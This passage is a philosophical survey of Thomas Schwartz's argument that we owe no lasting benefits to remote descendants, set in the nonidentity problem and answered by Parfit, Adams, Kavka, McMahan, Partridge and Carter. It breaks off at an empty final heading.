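# Thomas Schwartz's "Obligations to Posterity" and the nonidentity problem

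## Schwartz's argument and the ideas it rests on

Thomas Schwartz (1978), in *Obligations to Posterity*, argued that people alive today have no obligation to provide lasting benefits for their remote descendants. His reason was that a policy large enough to improve life several centuries from now will also change who is born in the meantime. The people who enjoy the better conditions will not be the people who would otherwise have lived with the worse ones, so the policy makes nobody in the remote future better off than that person would have been without it. Schwartz did not need to give distant people less weight than present ones, or to doubt that we can foresee their needs.

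The nonidentity problem, a name that goes back to Derek Parfit, is the difficulty of saying what is wrong with a choice that leaves people badly off when those people would not have existed had we chosen otherwise. Suppose a government dumps radioactive waste in the sea and the waste makes people ill three hundred years later. Had the government stored the waste safely, those people would never have been born. If they are still glad to be alive, whom did the government wrong? Most philosophers who have written about the problem try to avoid the conclusion that it wronged none of them. Schwartz accepted that conclusion, as Partridge (1998) remarks in *Should We Seek a Better Future?*.

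Schwartz earned his doctorate in philosophy at Pittsburgh, worked in economics, and moved to political science in the 1970s, according to an author note at the bookseller Alibris. He became a professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, and wrote mostly on the mathematical theory of voting. The Portobello Bookshop gives his dates as 1943–2024.

Schwartz's essay opens *Obligations to Future Generations*, a collection of eleven papers edited by R. I. Sikora and Brian Barry (1978). The papers in the first part discuss whether preserving mankind has value in itself. Those in the second take the existence and size of future generations as given and discuss what we owe them. Schwartz's essay is in the first part, but it also raises a problem for the second, because fixing the number of future people does not determine who they will be.

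### People, harm and wrongdoing

Schwartz's argument rests on the view that a person's identity depends on the particular egg and sperm he or she came from. A different sperm would have produced a different child, like a sibling. Carter (2001), in *Can We Harm Future People?*, explains that a slight change in the timing of intercourse, or even in temperature, is enough for a different sperm to fertilize the egg. Partridge puts the number of sperm at about two hundred million each time. He imagines a couple who read in the newspaper that Congress has voted to bury nuclear waste in Nevada, discuss it briefly and go to bed. The child they conceive is almost certainly not the one they would have conceived if they had not read the news.

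The argument needs only the claim that you would not have existed without the particular egg and sperm you came from. It does not need the stronger claim that origin alone determines who someone is. That claim is false, since identical twins come from the same egg and sperm and are still two people. Someone who believes that a person is a soul, which might have arrived in another body, could deny the weaker claim too. Crespi (2007), in *What's Wrong With Dumping Radioactive Wastes in the Ocean?*, sets that possibility aside by assumption. McMahan (1981), in *Problems of Population Theory*, thinks that on any plausible view a woman who conceived at a different time would have had a different child.

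On the comparative account of harm, an act harms a person only if it makes that person worse off than he or she would otherwise have been. This is hardly controversial in everyday cases. If my burst pipe floods your cellar, I have harmed you, because your cellar would otherwise have been dry. Carter applies the account to a case in which Andrea, Ben and Clara damage the environment, and Xerksis, Yolanda and Zak live in the distant future. In the nearest possible world in which Andrea, Ben and Clara stop, Xerksis never exists. There is no better-off Xerksis to compare with the actual one, so the damage cannot have made him worse off.

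The person-affecting restriction is the view that an act can be wrong, or an outcome worse, only if it is worse for some particular person. It is easily confused with the comparative account, which defines harm but leaves open whether an act can be wrong without being worse for anyone. A philosopher might therefore agree that Andrea, Ben and Clara harm nobody in the distant future and still condemn them because the people alive then will have worse lives than other people would have had. That philosopher would be appealing to an impersonal principle, one that ranks outcomes by how well people fare in them, whoever those people are. Schwartz had to rule out such principles as well. He did so without using the label "person-affecting" and, as Partridge notes, without referring to the philosophers who did use it.

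A life is worth living if it is good enough that the person living it has no reason to wish never to have been born. This standard may be low, since people in a crowded, polluted world might be poor and often ill and still meet it easily.

### From the policy to the conclusion

Schwartz's example is a restrictive population policy, P. Partridge points out that any effective policy meant to improve life many generations from now, such as conserving resources, would work as well. Limiting population is a different-number choice, because it changes how many people ever live, while a conservation policy might, at least in principle, be a same-number choice, between two futures with equally many people. This difference doesn't affect the argument, which requires only that the people in the two futures be different people.

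By Partridge's account the formal argument has four premises and five steps. He quotes the premise about reproduction, and says of the other three that together they explain what Schwartz means by obligation, harm and benefit. In a wording reconstructed from that description, the four premises are these:

1. If we do not adopt P, the distant descendants whom this significantly affects will be people who would not have existed had we adopted it.
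2. We have an obligation to someone to adopt P only if our failing to adopt it would harm that person or cost that person a benefit.
3. Our failing to adopt P harms someone only if it leaves that person worse off than he or she would have been under P.
4. Our failing to adopt P costs someone a benefit only if that person would have been better off under P.

The opening premise is the disappearing beneficiaries premise, after Schwartz's own phrase, "the case of the disappearing beneficiaries".

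Let Dora stand for any person who will live in the distant future if we do not adopt P. She would never have existed if we had adopted it, so she would have had no standard of living under P for her actual one to fall short of. We have therefore not harmed her by rejecting P. We have not deprived her of a benefit either, since P would have brought her nothing. So we did not owe it to Dora to adopt P, and the same is true of everyone else who will be alive then. Schwartz concluded that we have no obligation "to any of our distant descendants" to adopt the policy.

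That leaves the possibility that we owe it to the people who would have lived under P. But if we reject P, they never exist, so nobody can ever complain of having missed the better world. Crespi, who defends much the same conclusion, adds that it would be hopeless to give merely possible people a right to exist. Whatever we do keeps some of them from existing, so every policy would violate such a right. This part of the argument assumes that we cannot owe anyone the benefit of existing. Partridge gives the usual reason, which is that "better off" compares two conditions of one person, and never having existed is not a condition that anyone is in.

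If Schwartz's premises hold, he has shown so far that we owe P to nobody in the distant future. A reader could accept this and still say that we should adopt P, because a future of healthy and secure people is better than a future of sick and frightened ones. Schwartz answers that he cannot see how morality could require P of us unless we owed it to someone, "unless our not adopting P would, in some broad sense, wrong someone". This is the person-affecting restriction, applied to what we are obliged to do. Schwartz uses it to move from a conclusion about what we owe particular people to the essay's opening thesis, that any duty we have to provide lasting, widespread benefits to those who come after us does not reach "indefinitely or even terribly far into the future". Partridge later attacked him mainly on whether the formal argument supports so broad a thesis.

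Schwartz applied the same reasoning to the past. In a 1982 letter to Partridge, he wrote that people born after the Second World War would "have to be stunningly altruistic to regret any of Hitler's significant actions". The remark is shocking, but it follows the essay's reasoning. The war changed who met whom across most of the world, so hardly anyone born later would have existed without it. If people born later wish for their own sake that the war had not happened, they are in effect wishing that they had never existed. They can still regret it for the sake of those who suffered in it, which is presumably why Schwartz wrote of altruism.

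### Six generations

Schwartz's thesis applies only once one population has completely replaced another. Partridge reports that Schwartz estimated this would take about six generations, or 150 to 180 years if each generation lasts twenty-five to thirty years.

A simple model, which is an illustration and not Schwartz's own calculation, shows how a modest disturbance could produce that result. Suppose that people mate at random and that the policy disturbs 5% of conceptions in every generation. In the first generation, 95% of the people born would have existed anyway. In the second, a child would have existed anyway only if both parents would have and the child's own conception escaped disturbance. The share is therefore 0.95 × 0.95², or about 86%. Each later generation's share is 0.95 times the square of the previous one.

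The general formula for generation *n* is 0.95 raised to the power 2ⁿ − 1. The exponent is the number of conceptions in a person's family tree since the policy began: the person's own, the two parents', the four grandparents' and so on. By the sixth generation there are 63, and disturbing any one of them is enough for a different person to be born. The table shows the result alongside two variations. In the first, the policy disturbs only 1% of conceptions. In the second, mating is so non-random that people who would have existed either way have children only with each other.

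| Generation | Random mating, 5% disturbed | Random mating, 1% disturbed | Separate lines, 5% disturbed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 99% | 95% |
| 2 | 86% | 97% | 90% |
| 3 | 70% | 93% | 86% |
| 4 | 46% | 86% | 81% |
| 5 | 20% | 73% | 77% |
| 6 | 4% | 53% | 74% |

The rapid decline depends mostly on random mating, which makes the family tree double at each step. Without the doubling, the decline is slow, and about three quarters of the sixth generation would still have existed either way. Real populations lie somewhere in between. Partridge (2002), in *The Future – For Better or Worse*, gives the example of a farm hand in Kansas whose actions today will not affect who is born to a farmer in Papua for a few generations. But he is speaking of trivial private acts, whereas a policy that changes prices, jobs and the news reaches both families at once.

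Cutting the rate of disturbance from 5% to 1% delays the collapse by two or three generations but does not prevent it. Assuming a constant rate is also too cautious, because each new person who exists in only one of the two futures goes on to meet, marry and distract people who would have existed in both. For reasons like these, Partridge thinks that Schwartz, if anything, understated the case. Crespi goes further and expects the entire human population to be different within a few decades at most. That cannot be right about the whole population, since people conceived before the policy will live on for most of a century, but it may well be right about new births.

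In the model, the expected number of people who would have existed with or without the policy never reaches zero. In a population of eight billion, it is about seventeen thousand in the eighth generation and falls below one only in the ninth. This does little to weaken Schwartz's argument, because he denied an obligation to provide widespread benefits, and a policy that helps a few thousand scattered people among billions does not provide them.

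### The 1979 restatement

A year later, Schwartz presented the argument again, this time to economists and social choice theorists, in *Welfare Judgments and Future Generations* (Schwartz 1979). He dropped the example of population control and discussed long-range welfare policies in general, by which he meant policies designed to bring significant, widespread and continuing benefits to future generations, near and remote, at some sacrifice to ourselves. He argued that no appeal to the welfare of remote generations can justify such a policy, and he questioned whether anything else can.

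He did this by analyzing the claim that our descendants would probably be significantly worse off without P than with it, which defenders of these policies find obvious. According to Carter, Schwartz found two meanings in this claim. One is that some of our distant descendants would be worse off without P than those same individuals would be with it. The disappearing beneficiaries premise rules this out, because the same individuals do not exist in both futures.

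The sentence may instead be about a society. France has survived the complete replacement of its inhabitants many times, and it would still have been France with other inhabitants. In Schwartz's words, "One and the same society can have different individual members under different circumstances". So perhaps the distant future society would be worse off without P, with a lower standard of living and an inferior civilisation. Schwartz agreed that the society would exist either way, but denied that this gives us a moral reason to adopt P. He saw no ethical ground for preferring a policy that is better for something we call a society but better for no person, since failing to adopt it "would hurt not a single one of them".

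This reply depends on the person-affecting restriction. A society with a low standard of living is one whose members live badly, so anyone who thinks it matters how well people live, whoever they turn out to be, will say that concern about the society's decline was really concern about its members' lives. Schwartz did not refute this view. He had argued the same way in the 1978 essay, where, in a passage that Crespi quotes at length, he says that a benefit to "something called a society" that is no benefit to any person "constitutes no moral ground" for a policy.

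The later paper adds a point for economists, which is that the argument exposes a conflict between utilitarian and Paretian principles. Utilitarians add up everyone's welfare, while a Paretian counts a change as an improvement if it makes someone better off and nobody worse off. In a made-up example, P would lower the welfare of a thousand people now living by one unit each. Two centuries later, a thousand people would live at level 80 with P, or a thousand different people at level 30 without it. The utilitarian sum favours P by 49,000 units. But if we drop P, everyone now living gains and no one in the resulting future is worse off than he or she would have been, so the Paretian drops it. Economists often treat the Pareto principle as the one value judgment that nobody could object to, yet over a long enough period, following it means giving up policies that would make future welfare much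 higher.

Carter argues that if Schwartz is right, we can no more benefit distant generations than harm them. Suppose we plan to limit environmental damage, and someone proposes that we also repair some of it. The more ambitious policy would result in a different set of people, so it could not benefit those who would have lived under the modest one.

### Where the thesis stops

Schwartz's argument largely does not apply to nearer generations. On the main version of the model above, 70% of the third generation would have existed with or without the policy, and each of them can be better or worse off because of what we do. Crespi calls the generations in which some people but not yet all are different "transitional", and he holds that our duties to the members who would have existed anyway are like our duties to the living. Partridge rejects Schwartz's conclusion but also holds that such people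 fall outside the argument's scope and are not counterexamples to it. The argument therefore leaves much environmental policy unaffected. If a measure brings benefits within a century, its defenders can point to particular people who will gain from it, even though they cannot yet name them. The thesis applies to policies that burden people now and bring benefits only after several generations, such as the containment of long-lived nuclear waste.

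Another limit concerns lives that are not worth living. Howarth (1992), in *Intergenerational Justice*, cites Schwartz for the view that our only duty to the future is not to bring such lives about. Partridge explains the exception by saying that if we knowingly cause someone to exist who has good reason to wish never to have been born, it would have been better for that person if somebody else had existed instead. This explanation is somewhat at odds with Partridge's claim that we cannot compare a life with never existing. If that claim rules out calling a happy person better off for having been born, it should also rule out calling a wretched person worse off.

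The exception also shows that Schwartz's further claim wrongly equates "we owe it to someone" with "failing to do it would wrong someone." McMahan observes that the two differ. If we do our duty and create no wretched person, there is nobody to whom we owed it, but if we do create one, we have wronged that person. Schwartz needs the version about wronging if he wants to keep the exception, because only that version leaves room for a duty not to create miserable lives.

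The last limit concerns people now alive, many of whom care whether civilisation flourishes after them. Schwartz allowed that if enough of them do, this "may constitute some sort of justification for some sort of restrictive population policy". But he argued that the policy "would be no favor to our distant descendants", who could not reproach us for doing without it. In the passage Crespi reproduces, Schwartz says it would benefit those of us who "get their kicks from the prospect of a flourishing future society".

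This is less than a duty to conserve. Schwartz spoke of a justification, twice qualified it with "some sort of", and did not say that we would wrong anybody by ignoring the wish. His own test still allows for such a duty, because it requires only that we owe the policy to someone, and we can owe things to our contemporaries. If we sometimes ought to respect what our neighbours care about most, we might owe it to them to conserve. Crespi bases his practical advice on this point. He argues that policymakers should give people's concern for posterity the same weight as any other preference of comparable strength, even where it rests on what he considers a mistake. He also recognises that if people stopped caring about the distant future, perhaps because arguments like Schwartz's had persuaded them, the reason to make sacrifices for it would fade too.

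## How Adams, Parfit and Kavka met the same problem, and how McMahan reviewed Schwartz

Schwartz was one of four philosophers who published versions of the same argument between 1972 and 1982. The others, Robert Adams, Derek Parfit and Gregory Kavka, agreed with him that our choices affect who will be born, but disagreed about what follows. They held that we do have moral reasons to look after the distant future. They thought that if a theory implies otherwise because nobody will be worse off, the theory is flawed, and the flaw is probably the person-affecting restriction.

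### The order of publication

Some accounts wrongly credit Schwartz with discovering the nonidentity problem, which two earlier publications had raised. A reviewer of the anthology *Harming Future Persons*, for example, writes that the problem "was first mentioned by Schwartz".

The older paper is on theology. In *Must God Create the Best?*, Adams (1972) argued that a perfectly good God need not create the best world he could. He reasoned in part that the inhabitants of a less good world have no complaint if their lives are worth living and they would not have existed in the best one. Critics answered with the case of a couple who want to raise a child with a severe intellectual disability. They take a drug that damages their reproductive cells, conceive such a child and care for it devotedly. The child is happy on the whole, and any child they had without the drug would have had different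 genes and been somebody else. Adams replied that the parents had not wronged the child but had still done something wrong.

That is the nonidentity problem for a single family. Adams did not yet extend it to whole generations. In the same paper he gave the usual explanation of our obligations to future people, which is that they will probably exist, and if they do, we will have wronged them by acting badly now. He did not mention that if we acted differently, other people would exist instead.

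Parfit made the extension in *On Doing the Best for Our Children* in 1976, two years before Schwartz's essay appeared. He imagined a society choosing between a Short Term Policy and a Long Term Policy. Under the first, the quality of life is slightly higher for about three generations, lower for the fourth and much lower for several after that. But the people in those later generations would not have been born under the Long Term Policy, so the Short Term Policy harms nobody. It also benefits people now alive, which makes it the better choice under a principle based only on effects on particular people. Schwartz's argument is essentially the same, but he was willing to accept this result, while Parfit thought that giving the further future no weight "seems indefensible".

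Kavka (1982) says in *The Paradox of Future Individuals* that Adams, Parfit and Schwartz discovered the argument independently. He may be right about Schwartz, but Adams and Parfit had been in touch. In *Existence, Self-Interest, and the Problem of Evil*, Adams (1979) thanks Parfit for comments on a 1974 talk and says he owes much of his understanding of one point about future generations to Parfit's unpublished ideas.

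### Existence owed to past evils

In 1979, Adams asked how a perfectly good and all-powerful God could permit the evils we find in the world. He began with Leibniz, who compared people angry at God for tolerating the sin of Adam and Eve to a man of half-noble birth who is angry with his father for marrying beneath him. If the father had married someone else, he would have had a different son. Adams added an example from his own life. Without the First World War, his parents would probably never have met. The further back we go, the more of history's evils each of us depends on for our existence. Adams concluded that if our lives are worth living, God has not wronged us by permitting those evils.

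This part of Adams's argument does not cover the soldiers who died in the war, since they already existed and could complain on their own behalf. It also requires that everyone's life be worth living on the whole, which he admits seems unlikely unless some of us live on after death. Adams doubts the objection that an all-powerful God could have created the same people without the evils. If a person must come from a particular egg and sperm, those cells must have come from particular parents, who must themselves have come from particular cells, and he finds it implausible that the same ancestry could have occurred in a radically different history.

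The same reasoning applies to what we do now. If we leave no oil or coal for the people of 2140, they may think us unfair. But if their lives are worth living, our restraint would have done them no good. Adams says that if this reasoning made it all right to squander the earth's resources, that would discredit his own argument. He thinks it does not make squandering them all right, because our chief reason to conserve is a concern for "the kind of society to which our actions will lead".

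Schwartz had dismissed this appeal to society. Adams relies on comparisons instead of trying to refute him. He says a good person may accept sacrifices, and sometimes impose them on others, to preserve Welsh culture, or to defend political liberty without assuming that free people are happier.

Adams also responds to people who might object that it is unfair to burden them when no future individual will be better off for it. He imagines a society that has long made everyone share the cost of raising children. Its present members would not exist without that policy, so they have gained from it overall, even if it now burdens them more than it benefits them. But this response works only for old policies, and nobody alive today owes their existence to a tradition of leaving coal in the ground.

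### Two women, two programmes and a depleted world

Parfit's 1976 paper also describes two women. The first wants to become pregnant now, but has an illness that would give her child a disability. If she waits two months, the illness will have passed. The second plans to conceive in a few months and learns that her child will have a disability unless she gets treatment now. The treatment will not change when she conceives, so Parfit assumes that she will have the same child either way. If the first woman does not wait and the second goes without treatment, only the second makes her child worse off, because the first woman's child would otherwise never have existed. Yet it is hard to believe that only the second has done anything wrong.

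In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) turned the comparison into a choice between two medical programmes when there is money for only one. Doctors could test pregnant women for one condition and treat it, or test women who intend to conceive for another and advise those who have it to wait two months before conceiving. Either programme would mean 1,000 fewer children a year born with a certain disability. If we cancel the pregnancy tests, doctors could have cured the people who are later born with the disability. If we cancel the preconception tests, just as many people will have it, but they would not have existed had the programme gone ahead. Parfit judges the two programmes equally worthwhile. He calls this the No-Difference View, on which a bad effect matters just as much when it is worse for nobody in particular. Neither group would be worse off than the other, and he thinks that those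 whom doctors could have cured have no stronger claim to help.

In *Should Ethics Be More Impersonal?*, Adams (1989) doubts that this verdict applies very widely. Suppose the first programme tested eleven-year-olds for a disease that would disable them after puberty unless doctors treated it in time. Adams thinks most of us would then give the children priority, unless the other programme was much more efficient. If he is right, helping particular people sometimes counts for more, as Schwartz might expect, though it doesn't follow that nothing else counts.

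Parfit's main example for social policy is Depletion, in which a community uses up certain resources instead of conserving them. Compared with Conservation, the quality of life is slightly higher for three centuries, then much lower for many centuries. In Greater Depletion, the later people live about as well as people will over the next century. In Lesser Depletion, they live much better than we do now, though still far worse than people would have lived under Conservation. Every life is worth living, and none of the later people would have existed if the community had conserved. Parfit concludes that the lower quality of life must give us some moral reason not to deplete, and that we should therefore stop believing that what is bad must be bad for someone.

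To state this reason, Parfit proposes a principle called Q. According to Q, if the same number of people would ever live in either of two outcomes, it is bad if those who live are worse off than those who would have lived. Q is impersonal because it compares two groups without requiring anyone to belong to both. It explains why the first woman should wait, and it counts against Depletion if the numbers are equal. Parfit warns against presenting Q as a familiar principle about harm. We can tell a fourteen-year-old girl that waiting would be better for "her child", but the phrase then refers to whichever child she has. He compares this to a general who is always on the winning side because he changes sides whenever he is about to lose.

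Q applies only to same-number choices. When two futures contain the same number of people, the one with more total well-being also has the higher average, so people who care about totals and people who care about averages can both accept Q. When the numbers differ, one future can have the higher total and another the higher average, and Q provides no way to choose between them. Parfit called the principle that would settle such cases Theory X, but he did not find it.

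Parfit also asked whether an appeal to rights would avoid the difficulty. After a British politician welcomed a fall in teenage pregnancies, a middle-aged man wrote angrily to *The Times*. His mother had been fourteen when he was born, and he objected to the implication that she should have waited and had a different child. His childhood had been difficult, but he now had a good life. We could say that his mother violated his right to a good start in life. Parfit replied that a man who is glad to be alive can waive that right, which would undermine our objection to what she did.

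Parfit writes that "certain writers" accept that there is no objection to Depletion, calls their view "very implausible", and moves on. His note to this passage cites only Schwartz's 1978 essay.

### Other explanations of the wrong

Kavka's *The futurity problem* (1978) appeared in the same volume as Schwartz's paper. By McMahan's account, Kavka argued there that we ought not to add people if this leaves us less able to do well by those who already exist, just as someone who can keep only one promise should not make a second. He also held that creating extra happy people has value. McMahan thinks these claims fit together badly, because we have no comparable reason to make extra promises.

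In 1982 Kavka illustrated the nonidentity problem with two cases of his own. In one, a couple who had not planned to have children accept $50,000 from a rich man to produce a child who will be his slave. The slave's life is worth living, and he would never have existed without the bargain. In the other, a prospective parent takes a pill that heightens sexual pleasure but gives any child conceived under its effects a mild disability. Stopping to take the pill changes which child the couple conceive, so this child too is no worse off than he would have been without it.

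To solve the problem, Kavka extended Kant's rule against treating people merely as means so that it also forbids creating them merely as means. He also held that it is bad in itself for people to live what he called restricted lives, which seriously lack something that generally makes human life valuable, even if those lives are worth living.

The Kantian rule applies to the slave's parents, who create a child only for the money, but not to a society that burns its coal, because that society isn't creating its descendants for the sake of anything. For long-range policies, Kavka therefore has to rely on the impersonal judgment that restricted lives are bad. That judgment may count against a future of widespread poverty, but not against Lesser Depletion, where later people live better than we do. McMahan had already raised a related difficulty for the view that people have a right to some minimum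 level of welfare. If creating people below the minimum is objectionable in itself, it is objectionable even when nobody could have created happier people instead, which McMahan finds hard to believe.

In his 1989 reply to Parfit, Adams again looked for the reason in something other than anyone's level of welfare. He agreed that the permissive conclusion "seems obviously wrong", but questioned whether we can rank whole futures containing different people as better or worse. He proposed that we think of humanity's future as a vast shared project, which includes science, philosophy, the arts, the search for a more just society, and people's hopes for their grandchildren. On his view, we have reason to avoid policies that would damage this project, and it matters how the future grows out of the present, not only how well people live later.

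Schwartz could accept much of this. He had allowed that people's concern for a flourishing future may justify some provision for it, though not as a debt to our descendants. Adams says that caring about the project is "not morally optional", but defers the argument for this claim. He points out that Jonathan Bennett, another contributor to the 1978 volume, appealed to a similar commitment and said he did not regard it as a moral obligation.

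### McMahan's attack on the undefended premise

McMahan gives Schwartz about a page and a half of a thirty-two-page review. He thanks Parfit for help with the review, and he reads Schwartz's essay as a response to a problem that Parfit had already named. He accepts what Schwartz says about identity and harm, but rejects the claim that morality cannot require a policy of us unless we owe it to someone.

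Parfit had used the argument as a *reductio ad absurdum*, which refutes a view by deriving an absurd conclusion from it. McMahan quotes a satirical dictionary by the philosopher Daniel Dennett, which defines "outsmart" as embracing the conclusion of an opponent's reductio. He suggests that many readers will feel Schwartz is outsmarting them. They would sooner give up his premise than accept what follows from it, and they can do so easily because Schwartz offers no defense of the premise beyond saying that he cannot see how it could be otherwise.

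In a later note, McMahan suggests why the premise might have seemed obvious. The word "obligation" can mean something we owe to a particular person, like a debt, or, more widely, any moral reason for acting. He suspects that Schwartz conflated the two senses, and so assumed both that we owe every obligation to somebody and that we have no other moral reasons. If so, Schwartz may have shown that we have no debts to our remote descendants, but he has not shown that we have no moral reason to provide for them.

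None of this proves the premise false. McMahan weighs it against the judgment that we should not ruin the distant future, and finds the judgment more convincing. He also concedes that the other papers in the volume may leave us doubting whether anyone will find a satisfactory alternative. He says the inquiry "does not end, but only begins" with the problem.

### Does a wrong need a victim?

Schwartz's defenders can give a better answer than he did by arguing that the restriction belongs to an attractive account of morality. T. M. Scanlon holds that moral people want to be able to justify their actions to others on grounds that they could not reasonably reject. On this theory, an act is wrong if it leaves someone with a complaint that we cannot answer. In his notes, Parfit observes that nobody has a complaint about Greater Depletion, concludes that Scanlon's theory needs revising, and says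 that the same may be true of several other theories, including John Rawls's. So giving up Schwartz's premise may require revising more of moral theory than McMahan's brief discussion suggests.

The requirement that a wrong have a victim would also explain two common beliefs. Most people think it wrong to conceive a child who will be utterly wretched, but that a couple has no duty to conceive a child merely because he would be happy. A couple who have the wretched child wrong that child, while a couple who don't have the happy one wrong nobody. Parfit considers this the best explanation of the two beliefs, and rejects it only because it permits Depletion.

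Schwartz can then ask what his critics would put in its place. His own example was a restrictive population policy, which is a different-number choice, so Q does not apply to it. Suppose, to invent some figures, that in some future century there would be five billion people at welfare level 80 with the policy and twenty billion at level 30 without it. The total principle, which ranks outcomes by the sum of well-being, counts against the policy, because the larger population has a total of 600 billion units and the smaller one 400 billion. The principle also implies what Parfit calls the Repugnant Conclusion, that for any population of very happy people, some much larger population whose members have lives barely worth living would be better.

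The average principle favours the policy but has its own problems. It implies that adding someone with a very good life can make the world worse if everyone else's life is better still. Its verdicts also depend on whom we include in the average. McMahan imagines adding either 100,000 people at level 5 or 1,000 people at level 50 to a population of 10,000 at level 1. The smaller group gives the higher average, 5.45 against 4.64. If we also include a million people from the recent past, all at level 1, the larger group gives the higher average, 1.36 against 1.05, although nothing has changed for anyone the choice could affect. If we include everyone who has ever lived, whether a couple should have a child depends partly on how well off people were in the Stone Age.

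For those who still want to rank outcomes, Adams suggests that once a population reaches a certain size, a larger one is not better if its average and distribution of welfare are the same or worse. In the invented example, if five billion is above that threshold, the larger population is no longer better merely because its total welfare is higher. But "not better" doesn't mean "worse", so this suggestion removes an objection to Schwartz's policy without showing that we ought to adopt it.

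These difficulties make it hard to say what we should do about population, but they don't defend the restriction. It implies that every wrong has a victim, so a single victimless wrong would refute it. We can test it with a same-number version of Depletion, where Q gives a clear answer without Theory X. Anyone who thinks it wrong to impose a much lower quality of life on a whole future population for slight benefits now has grounds to reject Schwartz's premise, even before knowing what should replace it.

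A further question is how strong our reason to protect the distant future is. Parfit claimed that the lower quality of life gives us "some moral reason" not to deplete resources, which is less than the obligation Schwartz denied. Forty years after reviewing Schwartz, McMahan still thinks, in *Climate Change, War, and the Non-Identity Problem* (2021), that the effects on future people give us a reason not to cause climate change. But he also argues that this reason is somewhat weaker than many people suppose, which he finds disconcerting.

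## Whether the conclusion follows from Schwartz's own premises

McMahan disputed one of Schwartz's premises. Partridge and Carter tried to show something more damaging, that Schwartz's conclusion does not follow even if we grant most of his assumptions.

### The step Partridge says is missing

Partridge accepts that we don't owe a long-range policy to any particular person in the remote future. But he denies that this frees us from any duty to improve the lives people will live then, since we could have such a duty without owing it to those people. To reach the broad thesis that opens his essay, Schwartz needs the further premise that, in Partridge's 2002 wording, only acts that affect the lives of particular individuals can be morally significant. Partridge complains that Schwartz "neither articulates nor defends" this premise.

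Half of the complaint is fair, because Schwartz did not defend this step. But he did write that he could not see how morality could require the policy of us unless we owed it to someone, and that sentence supplies the missing step. Partridge quotes it in his earlier paper, at least in the version he later revised for his website, and calls the assumption behind it essential to the argument. That assumption is weaker than the premise he attributes to Schwartz in 2002, because it concerns only what morality requires. Schwartz could still call an act admirable, or a future regrettable, when nobody has a complaint. The argument therefore has no gap at this point, and Partridge's examples have to persuade us to reject the assumption, as he does.

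### The founders and the buried waste

One of these examples comes from the past. In 1787 the delegates at Philadelphia drafted the United States Constitution for "ourselves and our posterity" and left slavery in place. The Bill of Rights followed soon afterwards. No American alive today would exist if the founders had chosen differently or, as Partridge adds, if George Washington had sneezed. By Schwartz's reasoning, the Bill of Rights did not make today's Americans better off, and the survival of slavery did not make them worse off. Yet we praise the founders for the first and blame them for the second.

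Partridge thinks we are right to do so, because moral judgment requires us to set aside who we happen to be. Moral rules apply to people under general descriptions. For example, I should pay John ten dollars because he is the person I promised it to, and I should not leave broken glass on a beach because it may cut whoever walks there barefoot.

The beach example shows that we can have duties to people we cannot identify, but Schwartz never denied that. If I leave the glass, it will cut some particular person who would otherwise have gone home unhurt. Dora, who lives in the future without the policy, would not have existed with it. The example of the founders is a poor test because they wronged the people who were slaves in 1787 and many of those people's children, which is enough to explain the blame. A fair test would need a decision that hurt nobody for two centuries. When Partridge considers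 a bare choice between a happy life and a different, barely tolerable one, he says that we may have reached "moral bedrock" in preferring the happy one, and he offers no further defense. McMahan made much the same appeal.

Schwartz was willing to accept what his argument implies about the past, as his 1982 letter about Hitler shows. In 2002 Partridge quoted more of what appears to be the same letter, without naming the writer. The writer says that he should be "grateful", in a figurative sense, to Hitler for starting the war.

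Partridge's other main example, which develops a suggestion of Carter's, concerns two boys. A man buries toxic waste in his back yard, and the following night he and his partner conceive James. John is born to strangers hundreds of miles away, and his family later moves in next door. When the boys are ten, they uncover the container and both are seriously and permanently injured. The burial made John worse off. On the comparative account, it did not make James worse off, because his father would have had a different child if he had taken the waste to a legal site. Partridge finds this bizarre and cannot imagine a court treating the two boys differently.

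The example needs repair because James's father had ten years to remove the container, and removing it after James's conception would have spared James the injury without changing who he was. So even on the comparative account, he harmed James by leaving it there. To avoid this, suppose that the father died the day after the conception and nobody else knew about the waste. James's injury now results only from an act without which he would not have existed. Many people will still think that his father wronged him just as much as he wronged John. If they are right, this is a problem for Schwartz's argument, because a generation that buries long-lived waste, like the dead father, will be gone before the waste hurts anyone.

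### Carter's individual polluters

Carter tried to rebut Schwartz's 1979 paper without relying on such intuitions. He accepted the comparative account of harm for the sake of argument and argued that we harm remote people anyway.

In Carter's example, Xerksis, Yolanda and Zak would never exist if Andrea, Ben and Clara all stopped polluting. He then supposes that only one of the three polluters stops.

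| Who stops | Who is never born | Who is born anyway and is better off |
|---|---|---|
| Andrea | Xerksis | Yolanda and Zak |
| Ben | Yolanda | Xerksis and Zak |
| Clara | Zak | Xerksis and Yolanda |
| All three | Xerksis, Yolanda and Zak | Nobody |

Each polluter harms two people, although the three together make nobody worse off. This is odd but consistent. Carter thinks the individual harms are the ones that matter, because individuals are moral agents and present humanity as a whole probably is not.

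Carter also gives a more concrete case, in which workers have to bury radioactive waste in a thin concrete container, either at site A or at site B thirty miles away. They choose A, and in the distant future somebody comes across the cracked container and dies. The decision to rely on nuclear power may have determined who that person was, but Carter finds it highly improbable that the choice of site did. If the workers had chosen B, this person would have lived and someone else would have died. So the workers harmed a remote person, and those who voted for nuclear power are responsible for choosing a policy likely to lead to such harm.

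The step from the workers to the voters is doubtful. The victim can complain that the workers chose A over B, but cannot complain that the vote made them worse off, because without it they would never have existed. The vote corresponds to the decision to adopt or reject Schwartz's policy P.

Partridge objected that Carter's point holds only for insignificant acts and the near future. A small donation to the Sierra Club, an environmental group, won't change which children most couples have for a generation or so. But if a senator casts the deciding vote for the Kyoto climate treaty, an entirely different population will exist within six generations.

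In *On Harming Others*, Carter (2002) replied that the senator has no such power on her own. Her vote changes the population only because millions of people then comply with it, and any of their acts may harm or benefit someone. He distinguished two senses of "we". A striker who says "we are the greatest soccer team in the world" means the players together, since no single player is a team. Vietnam veterans who say "we were old enough to die in war but too young to vote" mean each of them separately. "We cannot harm remote people" may be true of us as a group but false of us as individuals.

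Partridge also pointed out that people donate and write to senators to bring about collective policies, and that Schwartz's argument fully applies to those policies. Carter answered that a policy affects the future only through the many individual acts that carry it out, and that we can judge each of those acts separately. Partridge's remaining objection was that Schwartz's argument does not cover people who would exist whatever we do. Carter replied that someone's existence may depend on the policy as a whole without depending on a particular act done under it.

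Carter is right about scope, since Schwartz was discussing people whose existence depends on the whole policy. His answer about the senator is weaker, because on the comparative account harm depends only on what would have happened otherwise. If a different vote would have led millions of people to act differently, it would have led to a different population, however many other people contributed. For readers who doubt that one person's pollution can hurt anybody, Carter suggests replacing Andrea, Ben and Clara with towns or countries. That makes the harm more plausible, but it also makes each polluter's decision more likely to change who is born.

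### How far a small act reaches

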